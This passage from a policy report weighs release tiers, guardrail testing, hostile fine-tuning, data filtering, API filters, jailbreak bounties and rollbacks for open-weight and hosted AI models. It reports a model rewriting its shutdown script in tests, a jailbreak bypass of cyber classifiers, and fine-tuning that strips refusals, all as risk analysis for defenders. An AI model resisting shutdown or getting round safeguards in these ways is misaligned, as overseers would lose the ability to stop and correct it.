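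A relative rule also gives the least cautious developer the most influence, because one company that publishes without any review raises the L1 ceiling for every company that follows the rule. A developer can also wait until better closed models turn its L3 model into an L2, as with the Partnership on AI's relative definition of "frontier". Conversely, the L3 boundary stays lower if closed developers keep their strongest models off the market.

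DeepSeek could fix much of this and keep its tiers, which are a reasonable way to decide how much testing a model needs. Before deciding whether to publish a model, it could require a red-line analysis at L1 as well, at least in domains where the strongest open-weight model is already close to a red line. It could also compare every candidate with the same set of models from a fixed date, which would give the "cumulative contribution" in its records a definite meaning. A competitor's release would still count as evidence about marginal risk, but it would no longer be enough on its own to exempt a model from the review.

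## Testing, safeguards and shared duties for open-weight models

Before publishing a model's weights, a provider has to test what people will download, which can behave very differently from the provider's own hosted service. The download lacks the service's guardrails, the filters and monitors on the provider's servers, and skilled users can retrain it. A provider can therefore test the same model in three conditions:

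| Condition | What the test measures | Whose use it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with guardrails | The whole service | An ordinary API customer |
| Weights alone, without guardrails | The model and its built-in safety training | Someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged |
| Weights after hostile fine-tuning | What the model can do once someone has removed its safety training | A skilled attacker, or anyone who downloads the attacker's version |

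Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary testing, in which evaluators send requests and read the answers, gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Tampering with a copy of the model and then testing it gives a better estimate of the upper limit. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in large models than in small ones. A reassuring result from a provider's small model is therefore weak evidence about its large one.

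### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

In November 2026 Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek's leading open-weight model, with and without guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work but, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), did not review or veto the findings, and its payment did not depend on them. The tests covered cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The evaluators compared the model with its predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

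In this evaluation, the shutdown script was rewritten in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. These figures come from one kind of test and are not rates for everyday use.

Guardrails also helped protect against misuse. When the evaluators tried adaptive jailbreaks, which an attacker adjusts in response to the model's answers, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk domain. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The smallest gain is less than half the smallest loss, so in at least one domain guardrails probably didn't make up for the drop caused by jailbreaks.

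With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. A hospital that downloads the weights can't rely on that finding unless it adds equivalent guardrails. People who run the weights on their own hardware decide whether to add them, as 范 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*.

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas. For example, it could help a user find and exploit security flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Such a model would probably be L1 under DeepSeek's new release levels, where the checks are lightest. Yet it broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through the guarded API. Concordia AI concludes that lower dangerous capabilities "do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk".

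Providers can draw only limited conclusions from this evaluation. The evaluators urge caution with the shutdown results because the model often recognised the tests as tests. They also worked only through an API and did not alter the weights, so the 40% figure describes the model as DeepSeek published it. Hostile fine-tuning could make the model behave worse.

More than one round of testing supports the finding. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down, although its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions.

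### Whether openness worsens loss of control

Concordia AI's framework with Z.AI does not include loss of control among the risks that openness changes. Brian Tse and colleagues promise to add it if evidence appears that publishing weights makes the risk worse. The framework appeared in the same month as the evaluation, which Tse also co-wrote.

The shutdown result may be a case where release type matters, because the gap between 40% and 12% comes from guardrails that a downloaded model lacks. A hosting provider can also cut off a misbehaving model at the server, even if the model has tampered with its shutdown script, while a downloaded copy runs until its operator stops it.

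But the same evaluation found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods, so its resistance to shutdown would have had few consequences. Some people who download it will add their own guardrails. A closed developer's staff may also use a model without guardrails, in which case the risk isn't specific to open models.

This evidence is too thin to quantify what openness adds, but it is enough to justify testing a model without guardrails for loss of control before publication. This adds little work if the provider is already running the other tests. DeepSeek has rated this risk, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also rates it, assessing a new model called Beam as having a "Limited" effect in four categories, including loss of control.

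### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous hostile fine-tuning could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, then measured the result. OpenAI never released these copies.

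OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's High level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The researchers chose to imitate an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, since one who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

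The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, while its general ability stayed intact. They then gave it specialised training and a web browser for biology, and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges for hacking.

The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get from it with jailbreaks.

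| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one internal benchmark and worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | Level or worse |
| Open-weight models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Human experts | Worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline |

The outside tests were a joint effort with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On these tests, the fine-tuned model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. On most of the internal biology benchmarks, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

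The hostile training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the hacking tests, the original model had never refused, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to use its browser 74% of the time. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, mishandled tools or stopped too early.

No model, including o3, solved any of the cyber ranges without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag challenges. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

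OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain, and the results contributed to the decision to publish.

### What the study could not show

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, so they underestimated how dangerous the other open-weight models could become. Their comparison therefore overstated gpt-oss's marginal risk, which supports their claim that this risk was small.

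Other errors would instead lead the tests to understate the risk. The training sets were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolding was basic, although earlier research had shown that more elaborate scaffolding improves results. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The researchers did not test self-improvement, which they considered far from the High level.

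OpenAI's test was good evidence of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss in August 2025, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker can do with the same weights now. Better scaffolding might correct the model's poor time management and clumsy use of tools, and anyone can add such scaffolding years after the weights are released.

Few providers have done as much. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without guardrails, which ChinaTechNews describes as the policy's centrepiece. However, removing an external filter is a much milder test than retraining the model.

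Beam's developers compared it with 12 open models, a broader set than OpenAI used, and ran every automated benchmark three times. They asked the biology knowledge questions in a single turn, without tools. This is a sensible way to measure what a model knows, but the gpt-oss study suggests that access to a browser can improve a model's biology results a good deal.

A smaller provider that can't spend a million dollars attacking its own model can still test a copy that no longer refuses requests and can use a browser. Those two changes accounted for most of OpenAI's gain in biology. The provider should record the attacker it assumed, the budget and the date, so readers can judge when the result is out of date.

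### Filtering the training data

One way to make a model safer under hostile fine-tuning is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

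The filter had two stages. Simple software checked every document against a list of suspicious terms and flagged fewer than 10% of the documents. The researchers then used a small language model to select which of these to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

The small language model used for filtering took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training, and the whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in other subjects. On one version of the biology test, in which a model rates each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance.

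The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

These results are less reassuring given how small the attack was. Its 300 million tokens were about 0.06% of the model's original training text, and it took 17 hours on two processors. By the usual formula for training compute, the filter used roughly 15 times as much computing power as one such attack. The experiment stopped at 300 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much more training an attack would need to succeed. The attacker in OpenAI's study could have done far more training, and once one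 attacker succeeds, others can download the modified model.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

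It is unclear how much this failure matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if dangerous information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows no biology may also be worse at finding and using the right papers. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until someone runs one, a provider should count filtering as a barrier for people who rely on what the model already knows, and test the model separately with a search tool.

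The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping that errors would be harder to correct than gaps. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology test.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It removed harmful documents from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from a comparison with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving. One explanation is that half the data on a subject is still plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the data on their target subject. Casper and colleagues agree that the details of the filter may matter, but note that developers publish too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

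The evidence supports filtering for whole areas of science, but it is weaker for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. This gap is serious because cyber attacks were the reason Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, some 1,700 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filters. A developer who discovers at the end of a long training run that unwanted material got through the filter may have to start again.

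### Training a model to resist tampering

Most providers already have a trained model and can't filter its training data after the fact. They can instead use tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make safeguards in the weights hard to remove. Some methods expose the model to simulated attacks during training. Others, called "unlearning", are meant to erase dangerous knowledge the model has already acquired.

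Outside testers have repeatedly undone these safeguards. Developers of new methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best withstand several hundred training steps, while ordinary safety training and unlearning often fail within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

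A likely reason is that this kind of training mostly hides an ability. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research in which fine-tuning added only a thin "wrapper" over capabilities, which further training soon revived. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless text, so even a company with no harmful intent could remove this safeguard without noticing while adapting a model for customer service.

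Even a good result is hard to interpret, because researchers measure resistance in training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and a defence that stops one attack may fail against another. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable data could be the attacker's real obstacle, but nobody knows how difficult that is.

The Partnership on AI's baseline practice of including safety features that are hard to remove is therefore in much the same position as in 2023. A provider can add tamper-resistance training, preferably to a model trained on filtered data, since the combination did best against several attacks. But it should not treat the safeguard as permanent when estimating residual risk. If the estimate depends on tamper resistance, an outside team needs to have attacked the safeguard, and the provider needs to report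 how much effort the team spent.

### Problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas:

| Area | What providers can do now | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filter out much of a scientific subject | Filtering across languages, media and model sizes; whether models infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text |
| Tamper-resistant training | Delay some attackers | Lasting resistance without damage to useful abilities; safe handling of information supplied at run time |
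| Tampering tests | Fine-tune a copy and test it | Which attacks to include; a common standard; how to test thousands of modified models |
| Staged release | Start with an API or selected testers | Practical forms of access between an API and a full download |
| Tracing copies | Mark the weights, or infer which model a variant came from | Marks that are hard to detect and hard to remove |

For a provider that plans to publish soon, the most urgent of these problems is the lack of a common standard for tampering tests, because without one a provider can choose an attack that its model will survive. It is also one of the easier problems to make progress on, since providers could agree to report results on a few standard attacks even before anyone knows the best set.

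Intermediate forms of access are further from practical use. A provider could keep some control by publishing most of a model and keeping a few layers on its own server, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. Encryption could let people run a model without reading its weights, but it is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, and the largest open models have a trillion or more.

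### Dividing the duties after release

When a model's weights are public, much of the remaining work falls to companies that didn't train it. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang wrote Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. It divides 15 measures among the model provider and three other kinds of organisation. An adapter fine-tunes the model for a purpose, as the makers of Meditron did when they turned Llama into a medical model. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face distributes models and sometimes runs them, and an application developer builds a product with the model.

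For each measure, the report of July 2024 names primary actors and sometimes secondary ones, who should support or adapt the work:

| Organisation | Primary actor for | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 12 of 15 measures | Filter data, evaluate the model, build in safeguards, stage the release, publish guidance and a licence |
| Application developer | 6 | Add filters suited to the product, label AI-generated content, monitor users, act on violations |
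| Hosting platform | 5 | Moderate the models it hosts, take reports of incidents, remove models or suspend accounts |
| Adapter | 1 | Add safety measures for the specific use |

The counts overlap because several organisations can share a measure. All except the adapter are primary actors for incident reporting, for instance.

The Partnership uses fake intimate images to illustrate how the duties are shared. The provider screens such material out of the training data, and both providers and adapters add content filters. The hosting platform removes models tailored to produce these images. The application developer detects attempts to generate them and lets users report them, and social media companies limit the spread of any that are still produced. No single organisation can do all of this for an open model, whereas the company behind a closed model may control most of these steps.

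Adapters are the weak point in this division. They can undo the provider's safety training, even by accident, yet they have a primary role in only one measure, which they share with application developers, and a secondary role in seven others, including safety evaluation and durable safeguards. Partnership on AI expects that adapters may need closer attention from policymakers as the sector matures. A better minimum would be for every adapter to repeat the provider's safety tests after fine-tuning and publish both sets of results, so that application developers could see what had changed.

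Hosting platforms have more influence than their five measures suggest. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A platform can remove such models or make them harder to find. If it also runs models for its users, it can monitor them much as an application developer would. This matters most for the largest models, because few people own the hardware to run them.

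The Partnership also suggests that platforms could review a model's documentation before accepting it. One objection is that reviews would slow down developers who publish frequent revisions. Another is that they might turn the platform into a publisher, responsible for everything it carries. A reasonable compromise is to require advance review only for models above a capability threshold and their derivatives, and to rely on reports for the rest.

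### Duties that nobody can perform

Once copies of a model circulate, no one can carry out some duties, such as replacing a faulty version for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

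A provider that publishes weights gives up recall, repairs for all users at once and monitoring of private copies, and no platform, adapter or application developer can take these duties over. Other measures on the Partnership's list have similar limits:

- **Complete transparency reports.** Nobody can report on what people do with copies on their own machines.
- **Full enforcement of the licence.** Only the rights holder or its representative can usually enforce the terms. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.
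- **Permanent labels.** With some effort, someone who has the weights can remove the marks that identify AI-generated content or the model itself.

Platform enforcement depends on accounts, so Srikumar and colleagues' measures work better against people who upload harmful models than against people who download them.

According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet established who is accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose, although a company that substantially changes a model can itself become a provider under European law.

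A provider can still look for indirect signs of problems by studying abuse of similar models offered through APIs and testing popular modified versions. It can also share warnings with platforms and other developers. Before release, it should agree with the main hosting platforms on whom to contact and what evidence would lead them to remove a version, because those discussions will take longer during an incident.

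## Managing risk behind a restricted API

A provider that keeps its model behind an API retains controls over its users. People get past each of these controls, so providers use several together. If an attacker gets past a filter, the provider can still close the attacker's account, and a good identity check makes it harder to open another.

### Identity checks and terms of use

Providers ask for the most proof of identity from customers who want a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI launched a programme that does this for security work in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). It began with automated identity checks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people who do more to prove that they are defenders. Individuals go through a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks,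 according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's help page says that members also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device used to log in.

The security key stops a thief who has learned a member's password. None of the listed safeguards stops a verified member who means harm, since an ID check confirms only who someone is. The check does, however, make a ban harder to evade.

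The terms of use then limit what a verified member may do. OpenAI's members may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. But a request to probe a server looks the same with or without the owner's permission, so the terms mostly keep honest customers within bounds and give the provider grounds to close an account. In November 2026 OpenAI tried to build the limit into a model, a version of Astra designed to keep vulnerability research in scope (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

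### Filters on requests and answers

Large providers filter user requests and model outputs with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags something, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said this affects under 5% of sessions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, had suggested similar routing for customers whose identity the provider has not checked.

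Outsiders tried to break the hacking filters in several ways. Some took part in bug bounties, in which a company pays people who find flaws. The worst possible finding was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The figures come from Anthropic's announcement and from SC Media's account of the system card, the safety report that accompanies the model:

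| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single, simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, trying to make ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's filters | 20 hours | No success |
| Unnamed partner, sending single harmful requests | 30 public jailbreak techniques | The model complied with none |
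| AISI | A brief first trial | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

AISI's specialists made partial progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short trial, which suggests that hours of effort are a poor measure of how hard the filters are to break. The system card describes breaking them as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which fits this evidence. Anthropic wrote the card itself, but it had reason to be careful because a bypass turned up almost immediately.

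Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government knew of their report by 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, then after *n* attempts:

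**chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99ⁿ**

If each attempt to get past a filter had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 50% in 69 and 95% in 300. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic maintains that what gets through contains too little to help an attacker. Still, providers need to monitor their filters because repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Closing an account after ten blocked attempts would keep its chance near 10%, whereas an unmonitored attacker could continue to 300 attempts and reach 95%.

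Filters also block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch requests that are probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious and the filters divert 5% of all sessions. Even if the filters catch every malicious session, 499 of every 500 diverted sessions are harmless.

The restrictions heavily affected biologists and doctors. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier over the summer with advice from outside experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable should now usually answer questions about lab results, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. The 85% figure doesn't show how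 many harmful requests the narrower filter lets through. On that point, Anthropic reports only that it checked that the classifier still generally fires.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, answers the complaints about overblocking by asking what the alternative was. Without the filters Anthropic would have withheld the model, so customers who dislike getting the older model 5% of the time would have had it 100% of the time. This is a good defence of a broad filter at launch. It gets weaker as months pass, because by then the provider could have narrowed the filter.

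### Monitoring and suspension

An attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, so detecting it requires looking across many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. It promises not to train on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after that period in almost all cases.

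Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* leaves a gap in the rule by letting some vetted security customers keep their existing zero-data-retention agreements until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own infrastructure. These customers can get a model with reduced cyber filters, so for now safety depends mostly on whom Anthropic admits. They may have a good reason to object to retention, since their requests can describe unpatched flaws, but it would have been safer to finish the monitoring system first.

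Under METR's template, a provider that detects misuse through monitoring bans the user and possibly alerts the police. A ban is fast and affects only one customer, but it comes too late for an attack the user has already prepared. Providers also sometimes ban the wrong person, most often a researcher who was testing the safeguards.

### Taking a model back

Closing users' accounts won't help if the fault is in the model. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. The company explained on 2 May that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

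So the problem got past every check before release, and the public then noticed it within days. A rough way to value the rollback is:

**harm ≈ harm per day × (days to notice + days to replace)**

A developer can roll back a hosted model soon after finding a fault, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting doesn't make the fault any quicker to find, though. OpenAI was lucky that the fault in its model was flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients might run for months before anyone compared the answers. A rollback also doesn't help people who have already acted on the model's advice.

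On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon bypass, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters. The order barred foreign nationals from using either. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

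The episode is evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model the same day, but also that withdrawal is a blunt measure when identity checks don't record the relevant fact. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If those findings are right, millions of harmless uses stopped because of a bypass that added very little risk.

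Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started work on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores a technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Companies have an incentive to score their own failures leniently, so the scale will be more useful if government testers apply it too.

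Partnership on AI defines three steps a provider can take when a model has problems: restrict it to fewer uses, suspend it during repairs, or retire it permanently. It also recommends that providers keep monitoring retired models for leaks. A retired model's weights can still leak because they remain in storage after customers lose access.

### How access widened in 2026

Providers add controls as their models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.6 had no filter that blocked cyber requests. By October, the filters on Anthropic's generally available models blocked most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking.

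Anthropic initially limited access to its strongest models to selected organisations. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, for defensive work on important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

| 2026 | Who got access | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations: Mythos Preview | Defensive security work |
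| 2 June | About 150 more, in over fifteen countries | Each had to meet security requirements |
| 9 June | The public: Fable 5. Glasswing partners: Mythos 5 | New filters for the public; 30-day data retention for both |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply and qualify | Three tiers of access, with reduced filters |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists: Mythos 5.2 | Admission through a verification programme for each field |

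Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. They needed the head start because Mythos can leave very little time to install an update once a flaw is disclosed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for one such flaw in the core of Windows.

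Anthropic strengthened the model's safeguards, rather than reducing its capability, before opening access to the public. It doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, built new filters and had outsiders attack them. In some fields, the filters now make little difference to ordinary users. On one benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

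OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full capabilities. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, OpenAI was especially cautious because of the earlier Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since opened the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, a support programme for defenders (ITmedia NEWS, 2026, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*).

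METR's template sets different standards for different dangers. For a model that could automate damaging cyber attacks, the template calls for identity checks, monitoring and "best-effort" filtering. For one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, the filters must be robust, and thousands of hours of attacks must have failed to produce a universal jailbreak. The public bounty on Fable 5's cyber filters involved about 1,000 hours, which would not have met the biology standard by itself.

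### Fine-tuning and copying

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that many developers offer fine-tuning through their APIs. Customers can therefore weaken the safety training of a hosted model too. The damage is smaller than with downloaded weights because the altered model still runs on the provider's servers, behind its filters and monitors. A provider that sells fine-tuning should assume that customers will remove the model's refusals, and test whether the filters still work on a copy that never refuses. Under METR's template, the provider may also require an identity check if a customer's training data could make the model much more capable in chemistry or biology.

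Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is harder to block. Each question a rival sends can be ordinary, so the useful signs are volume and coordination between accounts. Anthropic reports that it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude, and it routes requests that look like part of one to Opus 4.8. The copier still gets answers from a strong model, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how much copying this prevents.

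Anthropic's safety argument for the filter is that a copy of its model could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards. This is true, and the filter also protects Anthropic's business.

### Stolen weights and METR's exemption

Someone who steals the weights can use the model without any of the controls in this section. The theft amounts to an open-weight release to whoever holds the file, without the testing or filtered training data that a careful provider would have put in place first. Under METR's template, security therefore comes before every other control. The provider must be ready to protect the weights before it develops a model that reaches a dangerous tier, while identity checks can wait until it has customers. The required standard is SL3, a level defined by the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop most malicious attackers. The measures include encrypting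 the weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders.

In the November 2025 version of the template, METR requires strong security only for models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one" model that anyone can download. This exemption is ambiguous. The requirement could cover any model that matches even the weakest open-weight model, which would include nearly all models, or it could exempt a model as soon as one open-weight model surpasses it. Only the second reading gives the exemption a purpose, because nobody needs to steal a model when they can download a better one for free.

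That reasoning is sound for the risk that someone steals a model to misuse it, if the provider compares the models separately for each danger and after hostile fine-tuning, because a thief could fine-tune the stolen weights.

The exemption suits other threats poorly. An intruder who can reach the weights may be able to alter them, leaving customers with a sabotaged model even if a better open-weight model exists. The exemption is also of little use to frontier developers. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated for hacking, a leading model would qualify within about half a year of its release, but a company can't sensibly dismantle its security then and rebuild it for the next model. The exemption therefore mainly helps small providers whose models were never near the frontier.

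METR states that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. It drew the text mainly from the European code of practice and, in the later version, from Californian law.

### Providers as gatekeepers

The same controls let a provider exclude people for bad reasons. Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers and compared the policies of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that developers could favour research that matched their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Developers could also suspend the accounts of people testing a model's safety, and few had an adequate appeals process. Researchers often could not study the filters themselves. They also could not easily repeat experiments, because most developers were not open enough about changes to their models, and a quick, unannounced fix that protects customers can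 ruin a study in progress.

Those findings date from 2024, but developers can still decide who tests their models. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported in September that Anthropic had for the first time left AISI out of testing before a release. Three months earlier, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Whatever the reason, the arrangement was voluntary, so Anthropic could exclude AISI without anyone else's agreement.

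Competitors also object to limits on using the best model to build cutting-edge AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that at launch Fable 5 gave degraded answers to questions about this work. Anthropic later revised the system card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead. This helps outside testers, who need to know which model they are measuring, but competitors still can't get the best model's help.

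Providers can reply that they now have better channels for outsiders. Anthropic has opened a bounty for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and security teams and life scientists can apply for versions with fewer filters. These schemes suit people who find flaws in software or work on medicines, but they don't obviously cover someone who wants to study political bias or how a chatbot treats suicidal users.

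Harrington and Vermeulen propose cheaper access for researchers, fast appeals for researchers whom a company suspends, and a safe harbour, meaning a commitment that protects researchers who follow agreed rules from legal action. Criminals may pose as academics, which is a serious concern for exploit development but a weak one for most other research, because that research doesn't require lifting the dangerous-capability filters. Access with the filters lifted can have separate entry rules from access with them in place.

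Harrington and Vermeulen's most ambitious proposal is to let an independent body run a researcher access programme. The provider would keep control of its filters but could no longer refuse access to critics. Companies have little reason to accept this voluntarily, and the proposal is addressed to policymakers.

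## Managing models that stay inside the developer

Release guidance has usually recommended the fewest precautions for developers that don't release their models. Partnership on AI's short list for closed frontier models, for example, includes neither monitoring nor incident reporting. The reasoning is that a model can only cause harm if it has users, so a developer that keeps a model to itself can study and fix it before anyone gets hurt.

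This works for a music generator, which only produces audio for the few people who listen to it, but not for an agent that can run commands, because the agent can reach other people's systems without any customer asking it to. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached other people's systems in this way.

### Routes to harm without a release

The best-documented route is an agent that acts on outside systems during training, testing or staff use. Theft of the weights is another.

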